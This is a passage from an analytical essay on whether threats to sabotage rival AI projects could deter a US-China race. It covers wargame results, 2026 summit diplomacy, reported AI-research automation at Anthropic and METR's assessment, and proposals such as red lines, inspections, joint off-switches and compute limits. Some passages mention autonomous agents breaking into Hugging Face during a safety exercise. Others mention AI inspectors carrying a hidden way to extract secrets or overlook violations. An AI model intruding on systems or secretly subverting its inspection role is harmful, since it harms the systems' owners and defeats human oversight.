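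Hacking also encouraged some teams to go further. Schneider and her co-authors found that 43 written plans for the severe crisis aimed to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 19 combined hacking with attacks by other means, such as air strikes, and only four used such attacks without hacking. The target may explain why hacking encouraged escalation here instead of providing an off-ramp. A team that has shut down its neighbour's nuclear command has less reason to fear retaliation, so it can act more boldly. Sabotaging a data centre would not offer the same protection, because the other side's missiles would still work.

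No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis, and 9 per cent did in the severe one. All of those teams, about ten, had access to the neighbour's command system. If half the teams had access and it made no difference, the chance that all ten would come from that half would be about one in a thousand. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence, since it amounts to about three teams.

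Conventional force was far more common. In the severe crisis, 85 per cent of the plans included air attacks and 37 per cent a counter-invasion, so the neighbour's nuclear weapons did not stop most teams from fighting. Some of those attacks may have targeted the invading army rather than the neighbour's homeland. More importantly, the teams were defending their own territory, and a rival training an AI model at home is not a comparable provocation.

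Teams that knew of a weakness in their own command system did not rush to use their nuclear weapons first. Many players said it made them more cautious, and some doubted that their weapons would work. But many teams also planned to let junior commanders or automatic systems launch the weapons, so that hackers could not prevent a launch. Like Iraq after the raid on Osirak, these teams responded to a threat by making the capability harder to disable, but they also made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

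The game had no opponent and only one move in each crisis, so no player suffered retaliation or had to decide what to do after an attack failed. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately gave the teams a more powerful tool than real hackers are likely to have. One team planned to hack the neighbour's command system, reveal that it had done so and give the neighbour three hours to withdraw. This compellent threat relied on a secret capability, and the neighbour could have used the three hours to look for the flaw that the hack exploited. Nobody played the neighbour, so the game could not show whether it would have withdrawn.

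### Races to build advanced AI

Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that researchers in Britain and the United States have developed since 2018, has teams play against each other. Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose two policy actions and decide how to allocate their research effort, and they can keep either decision secret. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

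*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 included players who worked on AI or its governance, or were training to do so.

Theft of trained models or research secrets was one of the most common events across the games. Governments also sabotaged research through hacking and older methods of espionage. In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI. In the facilitators' example, China and the Chinese technology company Tencent launched a joint cyber operation to halt a project at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Some attacks late in the games were military, and a few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The facilitators give few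 counts, so "quite a few" could mean five games or twenty.

Players seldom used military force before the last stage of a game, except over Taiwan. In about a third of the more recent games, China's actions towards the island were driven mainly by competition for computing power, and Chinese forces invaded to seize its chip factories. The invasions set Western companies back considerably, but the facilitators found that disrupting the chip supply generally slowed AI progress without stopping it. Players who wanted to use force against a rival's AI programme evidently found Taiwan's chip supply a more natural target than data centres on the American mainland, which fits Mazarr's doubts about attacks on a nuclear power's homeland.

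Hacking was often decisive late in the game, mostly because it let one side steal the other's research. Occasionally one side gained such a large advantage in hacking that the game ended before anyone had built the most advanced AI. More often, several teams built it in the final turn. Stealing a rival's work helps a state that fears being left behind, but it does not stop the rival's programme.

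Abecassis gives a similar account in MIRI's essay on the sabotage proposal. He draws on an exercise he calls Superintelligence Rising, presumably the same game, and on one based on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen even unrestricted hacking or missile strikes halt AI development in a game. This evidence is anecdotal, since he doesn't say how many games he saw and calls his sample limited. He is also arguing that sabotage only delays AI development.

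The games are evidence of what players will try, but even a full count would not show how well sabotage works. The results of attacks mostly reflect what the designers and facilitators believe about hacking and missiles. In Intelligence Rising, for example, the facilitator uses judgement and dice to decide whether an attack succeeds.

The games offer little evidence that fear of sabotage restrained the leading side. Players saw theft and hacking from the early turns, but leaders often kept going until the runner-up attacked. In some games, players paused development before anyone had built the most advanced AI. This allowed time to check its safety and, according to the facilitators, often prevented a catastrophe. But no team that was ready to deploy the technology held it back over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. In the few games where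 companies and governments agreed to slow down or work together, at least one party usually cheated.

In these games, cyberattacks sometimes led the two sides to negotiate, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope they would. But the talks came late and under time pressure, and usually failed to produce terms that satisfied both governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a good outcome depends on agreeing, well before the end, that each country will keep its own system of government whoever wins. They think the runner-up attacks because it expects to lose its independence. A threatening state usually has to give its target assurances, but in these games it needed assurances at least as much as the target did.

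### How far players resemble leaders

Players' decisions in a wargame have no real consequences, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. Players may take risks that would frighten them in office. They may also hold back because they want to look responsible in front of colleagues, and no general or voter is pressing them to act. One player in the game about nuclear command reported being "overruled and impeached" by teammates for wanting to use nuclear weapons. Games seem to hold people's attention better than surveys. When Schneider and colleagues tested people's understanding of the scenario, 97.5 per cent of players in an online version answered correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who read the same material in a survey.

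Late attacks on the leader in Intelligence Rising may exaggerate how willing a real runner-up would be to attack. A team that attacks in the last turn does not have to govern a country after the war it has started, and it can see that it will lose if it does nothing. A real government would expect to live with the consequences and might think it still had time.

The designers also tell players that radically transformative AI is possible, and they set a faster pace of progress than they thought most likely, although they later found it closer to reality than they had expected. In the worked example's terms, players start with a high value of d, the chance that the leader will come to dominate. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) suggests how much this matters. It describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US government during a simulated crisis over artificial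 general intelligence. Those who thought that such AI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response. RAND did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who already favoured confrontation may have been more inclined to hold them. Still, players in a game that builds this belief into its rules will probably choose sabotage more often than a cabinet that is still debating it.

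The players of Intelligence Rising were also an unusual group. Many came through the facilitators' own contacts, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk. Most players were from Europe or the United States. They were less comfortable playing China than playing Western governments, and even American players struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one. Players usually portrayed Chinese leaders as consistent, and as at least as careful about AI safety as the Americans. When the Chinese team attacked an American project, the people who made that decision were mostly Westerners, and the facilitators were not sure how accurate any of the portrayals were.

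## The United States and China in 2025 and 2026

Wargame players readily sabotage a rival's AI programme, but they are told from the start that advanced AI will decide the game. The conduct of real governments, which have been told no such thing, has provided a rough test of the MAIM proposal since its publication in 2025. If MAIM is the default, as Hendrycks and colleagues claim, threats of sabotage should have begun to appear as AI systems took over more of the work of building their successors. In 2026 AI systems took over much more of that work, and the American and Chinese presidents met three times between May and November, but news reports of their meetings mention no threat of sabotage.

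### How close the laboratories are to the red line

Hendrycks and Khoja draw the red line at an intelligence recursion, with "a huge fleet of AIs" at work. They do not count research in which AI only assists people as crossing that line.

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published figures on AI's role in its own research, using a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without any human). According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" refers to AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5, so on these figures the company had not crossed Hendrycks and Khoja's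 red line.

The figures are self-reported. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude investigated how staff and AI systems carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. It is hard to say which way this would bias the result, because a company may want to look advanced if it is about to sell shares, or cautious if it fears regulation.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, provided an outside check in November with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks on the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration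 to AI. People still controlled the research and mostly used the models as assistants, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is far above the measured acceleration, so staff estimates are a poor guide to the pace of the whole programme.

Anthropic also has its own threshold for the speed of progress. It counts progress as dramatically accelerated when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has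 already crossed it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more guarded and concerns an earlier date. It finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

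A laboratory can therefore double its pace without crossing Hendrycks and Khoja's red line, because the line depends on autonomy. MIRI had predicted this difficulty. The share of work that Claude led rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, yet Anthropic took no single step that a foreign government could have singled out. The difference between AL4 and AL5 may also become a matter of opinion. If a researcher glances at hundreds of results a day and approves them, Anthropic could call the work supervised and a Chinese official could call it autonomous.

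### What the two governments did

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Just before the Washington summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026). The summit produced a channel for reporting such incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

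ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American text refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the technology in general "super intelligence", so the American wording does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. This looser usage makes a red line harder to communicate, because an American warning about "super intelligence" could now refer to almost any AI system.

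In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the plans for the dialogue were that the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The agreement restricts how armed forces may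 use AI but does not limit research.

The incident channel could still make an accidental conflict over AI less likely. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that one trigger for an alert would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might well have suspected American sabotage. A prompt call could correct such a mistake if Beijing believed the caller. But a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so the channel can't by itself show whether an attack was deliberate.

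Trump refused to slow AI development because he thought doing so would help China catch up, Sedensky reports. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he also opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. In these accounts he worries about losing a competition and does not mention a Chinese attack on American projects as a reason to slow down or to press on.

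None of these reports describes a threat by either government to sabotage the other's AI projects, or a level of AI progress that either would refuse to tolerate. They also describe no act of sabotage against an AI project that one government blamed on the other. But they cover only a small part of what the two governments say, and an official may have threatened sabotage in a military journal or a private meeting.

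The nearest thing to a threat concerned trade. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* adds that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. China could carry out this threat by again banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that industry needs. It had suspended an earlier ban, but the suspension was due to expire later that month. The threat was therefore more believable than a threat to bomb a data centre. But China wanted the United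 States to stop holding back Chinese AI, and did not ask it to halt American AI development.

American chip controls slow a rival's AI programme, as sabotage is supposed to, but they do so openly, with little risk of war and without anyone having to prove that the rival has crossed a line. The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* starts with espionage and does not include trade restrictions. A government that can delay its rival by refusing to sell to it has less need of the higher rungs. The target also responds much as it would to sabotage, by making itself less vulnerable. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

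### What a lead in AI would be worth

Whether either government would go beyond trade measures depends on what it thinks it would lose if the other got far ahead. Scholars disagree sharply about this.

Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would let one nuclear power dominate another. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the leading state would need either to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, and nobody could test the operation beforehand. If it depended on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, it would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time, though these figures are illustrative and not Fearon's.

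Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence is even less likely, because the rival could deliver its bombs in other ways, such as smuggling them into the country or hiding them on the seabed. Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon allows that AI able to control people's minds would change his conclusion, but he says nuclear weapons might not then be among anyone's five biggest problems.

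He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. That is why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion despite its tiny economy.

If Chinese leaders share Fearon's view, they have little reason to risk a war over an American data centre, because China's nuclear weapons would still keep it secure. The auction also favours the target of an attack, since a state whose homeland has just been attacked is likely to care a great deal. But Fearon's argument leaves some danger. He expects that better AI could help a state take or defend disputed territory, so a large American lead might put Taiwan beyond China's reach. He also says he has no considered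 view on AI systems that pursue their own aims, so his argument does not address half of the case for sabotage, which is the fear that a rival will lose control of what it builds.

Mazarr puts less weight on nuclear weapons and more on how long AI will take to have an effect. He expects progress to be gradual, partly because it needs new methods, and he expects many of AI's benefits to take years to reach the battlefield or the factory. However capable the AI, scientists must still validate its discoveries and companies must still manufacture the products it designs.

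In Fearon's 1995 model of a rising rival, whether the declining state attacks depends partly on how fast power shifts. In the example given earlier, state A's chance of winning a war was about to jump from 0.5 to 0.8, and state B attacked. If A instead gained 0.05 in each period and took six periods to make the same climb, with the other numbers unchanged, the condition for attack, δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², would fail every time. At the first step, the left side is 0.495 − 0.5 = −0.005 and the right side is 0.01. A could always offer B enough in the current period to make waiting better than fighting, so B would never attack, even though it would end up just as weak. Gradual progress could therefore remove the incentive to strike even if superintelligence proved as decisive as Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

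Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Much of their evidence comes from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that a temporary lead could turn into a durable advantage, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has discussed doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. Both men have an interest in making their products sound powerful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state can't base its security on the hope that the two executives are wrong.

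In that account, a state is most willing to attack just before the recursion or early in it, because a later attack would probably come too late. A leader who accepts this account has a reason to strike on weak evidence, whereas one who agrees with Mazarr has a reason to wait for better evidence and may wait for years.

METR's findings do not settle the dispute. The researchers saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, which favours Hendrycks and Khoja, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. But a doubling of pace over a year is far short of a decade's research in a month. And METR measured benchmark scores, whereas Mazarr expects the delays to come later, when people try to turn better models into weapons or goods.

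### What leaders believe and what they can see

Mueller stresses that a government acts on its leaders' beliefs, whichever of these scholars is right. He writes that an AI race can cause a war only if it gives some leaders a motive to use force and they then decide that using it is a good idea. Both steps depend on what those leaders expect AI to do. Even if Fearon is right that American AI could not disarm China, Chinese leaders might attack if they thought it was about to. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right but Chinese leaders do not believe in a recursion, those leaders will let one begin.

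Mazarr reports that the little evidence from Beijing shows no fear of a single decisive moment. Chinese experts think that using AI matters as much as having the best model, and that open-source models, which anyone may copy, can win China influence abroad over the long run. Mueller adds that China might be content to let American companies lead and then follow quickly. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this would gain more from copying American models than from provoking a war over them.

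Hendrycks and Khoja take the opposite view. They argue that because many American security analysts understand the strategic importance of AI, one should assume that Chinese analysts do too. American planners can sensibly assume this, but the assumption is not evidence about China, and an analyst's warning may never persuade a president. According to Global Times, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. This sounds more like concern about accidents than fear of American domination, though Xi's remarks to a guest are weak evidence of his private fears.

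The Chinese government almost certainly saw the news from the laboratories, because IT之家 published Anthropic's figures in Chinese on the morning of 18 September, six days before Xi spoke at the White House. It is much less certain that a foreign government could judge how far American research had actually progressed.

Jason Ross Arnold explained in an August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers why a rival's AI progress is hard to measure. Governments can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms or more efficient use of data, which leave little to photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had needed far less money and equipment than comparable American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold adds that advanced AI work is spread over many laboratories and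 sites and could progress faster than intelligence agencies can report. More spying would help, but spies who can measure a rival's progress can also steal its work, so the rival has good reason to treat them as a threat.

The evidence from Anthropic supports him. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, so an agency that tracked only chips and data centres would have had no warning of it. The agency would also have learned little by testing the models that Anthropic sells. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration becomes clear only when you include the models that Anthropic has kept for its own use.

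METR saw those models' results at Anthropic's invitation, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The redactions may well be prudent, but they leave a Chinese official knowing that an American company has doubled its pace without knowing why, or whether the pace will double again. The official has good reason to be afraid, but knowing so little is a poor basis for deciding to attack.

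Arnold thinks the United States faces the harder task. Chinese companies have close ties to their government and are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones. China releases many of its models openly, which shows outsiders what those models can do but not what a company is holding back. An American threat to sabotage a Chinese recursion would therefore be less believable than a Chinese threat to sabotage an American one, because the United States would be less likely to know that the recursion had begun.

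### Why no threat has appeared

China has the stronger motive to threaten sabotage because it is behind. If neither government has made such a threat, there are several possible reasons, and the United States would want to know which one applies to China.

The simplest explanation is that nobody has reached the red line. Anthropic reports no fully autonomous research, and OpenAI's target date is more than a year away. This would explain why no one has attacked, but not why no one has issued a warning. A threat can deter an act only if it is made beforehand, and Hendrycks and Khoja want states to explain in advance what would provoke them. If Cotra's extrapolation is even roughly right, a government that means to draw a line has little time left to do so. Still, METR published its findings only two weeks before the Shenzhen summit, and governments seldom change policy that fast.

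Disbelief in the danger would explain more of the record. Chinese leaders who saw American AI as a familiar kind of commercial and military challenge would press for access to chips, warn about accidents and protect the trade truce, as they did. That view of American AI also fits what Mazarr reports about official Chinese thinking. Similarly, an American government that expected Chinese AI to threaten the country's survival would be unlikely to keep licensing sales of any advanced chips to China. However, friendly behaviour requires little sacrifice, so a worried government could behave in the same way while it prepared for something else.

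Chinese leaders may also believe in the danger but be unwilling to fight over it. In the worked example, they would be unwilling to launch a missile strike if they put the chance of American domination at 50 per cent. Their silence would then be slightly surprising, because even a government that would never strike might gain by bluffing. But a public threat could lead the United States to tighten chip controls and guard its data centres better, and Chinese leaders would lose face if Washington ignored it. A frightened but cautious government might reasonably prefer to negotiate, and to outsiders its diplomacy would look much the same as that of a government that was not afraid.

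Secret action is the hardest possibility to test, because hackers can stay hidden for years, as Volt Typhoon's did, and sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. Espionage is plausible. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said the two presidents did not discuss the allegations. Successful sabotage is less plausible, at least at Anthropic, where progress roughly doubled in speed. Private threats are also possible. The press did not report the Chinese remarks about Volt Typhoon in Geneva until four months later, so any warning Xi's officials gave in September or November 2026 might not yet be public.

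The evidence best fits a combination of disbelief and a red line that still looks distant, but it is thin and comes mostly from what officials chose to say in public. A private Chinese warning would most change this assessment, because the American government would then know of a threat that outsiders do not. Without one, Washington has no good way to tell whether China is indifferent or waiting. Hendrycks and colleagues require each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, and neither government had established that, at least in public, by late November 2026.

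## Proposals to make the threat believable or to do without it

A government that wants its readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge must create the conditions for it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, and MIRI would move the red line to where a rival can see it. Other strategists would rather make AI projects so hard to attack that the threat stops working, or reduce the danger of war without relying on the threat. Most of these proposals change one term in the worked example, such as the chance that an attack succeeds or the risk that it starts a war, so the example helps to compare them.

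### Declared ladders and red lines

A threatening state could publish its escalation ladder, so that a rival knows which acts will bring which response. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to tie sabotage to concrete national security interests and to refine their red lines in continuing talks. Publishing the ladder would mainly reduce the risk that the target misreads limited sabotage and escalates. In the worked example, lowering the cyberattack's risk of war from 0.1 to 0.05 would cut China's expected loss from 42 to 36. A public declaration would also make backing down more embarrassing for Chinese leaders.

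Mueller, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that an opponent can go right up to an explicit line without crossing it, when a vaguer warning might have kept it further away. He adds that leaders dislike promises that limit their choices, and that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly declined to carry out such threats over the past decade. If Press is right, a rival might overlook that record but would still consider what the threatening state stood to gain by acting. Publishing a ladder does not change that gain, except that by acting the state would avoid the embarrassment of a retreat.

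### Agreeing to stay vulnerable

An escalation ladder is little use if its lower rungs, such as cyberattacks, stop working. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to reach understandings not to harden their data centres. They compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. Delaney says supporters of MAIM might also not want AI companies to adopt the highest standard of cybersecurity. With weaker security, rivals could see more of what the companies were doing, and they would have less reason to turn to missiles because cyberattacks would still work.

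But if Chinese hackers can enter a network, criminals and terrorists may be able to as well, and the rest of the 2025 plan tries to keep dangerous AI away from those groups. A promise to leave software flaws unrepaired would also be hard to check. Satellites could count many of the radars and launchers that the 1972 treaty limited, but nobody outside a company can confirm that it has left a flaw in place. Mueller points out that the American AI industry is large, duplicates much of its equipment and belongs mostly to private firms, so making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be physically and politically difficult.

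The reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested a better version of the idea, in which states that valued mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their computing power concentrated even if technical progress allowed them to spread it out. A rival could check that advanced chips stayed in a few large buildings more easily than it could check that software stayed insecure, and concentrating the chips would not help thieves.

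Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres built far from cities. Fewer people would die in an attack, so the attacker would have less reason to fear massive retaliation and its threat would be easier to believe. In the worked example, once remote siting had cut the risk of war from 0.3 to 0.25, China would prefer a missile strike to waiting if cyberattacks no longer worked. Remote siting would also make the threat slightly less frightening, because the United States would have less reason to fear a war. The United States would hold back only if it thought a strike at least 74 per cent likely, up from 70 per cent.

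Mueller mentions the opposite tactic, in which a state places its AI facilities near civilians so that an attack looks more likely to escalate. A government that built its facilities in the desert would give up that protection and make its rival's threat more credible. It might still do so if the rival did the same, or if it expected an attack anyway and wanted its citizens away from the target.

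### Inspections and joint off-switches

MIRI objected that a state needs inspections before its threat can work, so it cannot use the threat to obtain them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the danger of sabotage gives them one. They also argue that wary rivals would refuse a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. Threats and inspections might therefore develop together, with a little openness making the threat slightly more precise. The bombing of Iran led to fewer inspections, but in that case the attackers had already carried out their threat.

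Even willing governments would find inspection awkward. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Mueller, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look so alike that inspectors have to examine a system closely to tell them apart, which can expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using AI systems as inspectors. Such a system could in principle study a laboratory's code and report only whether the laboratory was complying. The two governments would first have to agree on who builds it, and each would suspect the other of adding a hidden way to extract secrets or to make the inspector overlook violations.

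Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches without explaining how they would work. Such a switch could let either government shut down a cluster of chips in the other's territory. A shutdown would need no hackers or missiles and would destroy nothing, so it would be very likely to succeed and fairly unlikely to start a war. The switch would also provide a clear red line, because disconnecting it is a single act that the other government would notice, whereas a company can approach fully autonomous research gradually.

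The target would worry that its rival might use the switch during a quarrel over Taiwan, or that a third country's hackers might seize it. Requiring both governments to agree before a shutdown would prevent misuse, but it would also give the target a veto. The switch would also not stop a secret cluster built without one.

### Responses that no leader has to order

An automatic response would take the decision away from a leader who might prefer not to carry out the threat. In a footnote, Mueller calls this the ultimate way to make a threat of retaliation credible and cites Herman Kahn's imagined "doomsday machine". Mueller is discussing how a target might deter attacks, but a threatening state could automate sabotage in the same way.

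In the worked example, China would not choose to fire missiles, but the United States would halt if it were certain that China would. China could therefore gain from a machine that fired them automatically. But suppose the machine had an error rate of just over 2 per cent a year, which would give it a one-in-five chance of firing by mistake within a decade. A mistaken strike would still carry a 30 per cent chance of a war in which each side loses 150, so each side's expected loss from errors would be 9. China might accept that, since its best alternative is a cyberattack with an expected loss of 42. But the United States would now expect to lose 9 even if it halted. It would therefore halt only if it thought the machine at least 77 per cent likely to detect and punish a violation, up from 70 per cent without the errors.

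No existing instrument comes close to that for an intelligence recursion. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, but METR needed 11 weeks and Anthropic's cooperation to estimate how much AI had accelerated one company's research. A machine that reacted to something easier to measure, such as electricity use, might attack data centres that were doing nothing forbidden. If both countries automated their responses, a Chinese false alarm could bring American retaliation before anyone could stop it.

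A government could instead authorise commanders in advance to act without consulting it. A commander could question a doubtful signal, but would have the same poor evidence as a president and less experience of diplomacy. Such authority would be least dangerous for cyberattacks, but in the example the United States would not halt even if a cyberattack were certain.

### Red lines at chips and computing power

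MIRI's Abecassis suggests replacing the red line with an earlier one, either at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can find factories and large clusters much more easily than they can judge how autonomous a research team has become. A state that notices a violation early can also try mild measures before it considers a missile strike. However, an early line delays advanced AI as a whole, including benefits that both countries want.

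*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also written at MIRI, turns this idea into a draft agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition and at first be the only members of its governing council. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), slightly less than many near-frontier models of the time had needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.

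Nobody could gather more computing power outside monitored facilities than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a hidden cluster of the permitted size would take two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one. To find larger clusters, the coalition would combine supply-chain records, intelligence, power monitoring, short-notice inspections and whistleblower reports.

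The coalition would enforce these limits with export controls on chips and the equipment for making them, then with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, it would disrupt the offending project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had proposed a similar last step in Time in 2023, arguing that the signatories of a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

That threat would be quite believable against a country without nuclear weapons, since an attack by the coalition would resemble the raids on Iraq and Iran, but with both leading powers behind it. It would be much less believable if the United States or China broke the agreement, because the other would still have to fear a nuclear war. But the injured country could make the more modest threat of restarting its own programme. Mueller observes that some retaliation is easy to believe because the victim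 would want to carry it out anyway, and a state that caught its rival cheating would want to resume the race. This threat would deter cheating only if the victim could find out before the cheater was far ahead, which is a good reason for strict limits on computing power.

The main difficulty is that algorithms improve. As they do, a training run of a given size produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold becomes less safe. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some AI research, and would verify the ban through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. That brings back much of the problem that the early red line was meant to avoid. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in computing power makes the problem look more urgent. The draft lets people keep using existing models, and an inspector who confirmed that chips were only running such a model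 might not know whether it was doing forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that progress in AI could weaken the plan and that the political will for it did not yet exist. Trump's refusal to slow AI development in 2026 suggests that political will is still lacking.

### Making sabotage fail

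Wildeford and Delaney's alternative strategy for the United States was to harden its AI projects, conceal how advanced they are and promise massive retaliation for any attack. Hardening makes sabotage less likely to succeed, concealment makes it harder for a rival to know when to strike, and the promise of retaliation increases the harm an attacker can expect to suffer. Together, these measures might well protect a project from sabotage.

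Stronger security could also frighten China. Wildeford and Delaney say the strategy keeps open the option of a decisive American victory, an outcome that would give China a reason to attack. Security can also serve innocent purposes, such as keeping out thieves, but a rival cannot easily tell why a state has adopted it. In Hendrycks and Khoja's view, a state that hardened its projects and rejected all talks would confirm its belligerent intentions, and they expect an opaque, heavily protected race to cause panic.

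The danger may be greatest while the defences are being built. Suppose cyberattacks no longer work, Chinese leaders put the chance of domination at 0.6, and American engineers are moving a project underground, which will cut a missile strike's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.3. Before the move, China's expected loss is 57.6 if it strikes and 60 if it waits. After the move, its expected loss from a strike rises to 74.4. China would therefore strike before the move or not at all. Israel likewise bombed the Osirak reactor before it started operating.

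If the project survives that period, China can no longer stop it and can only threaten punishment. A government that has hidden its work then also cannot easily prove that it has stopped.

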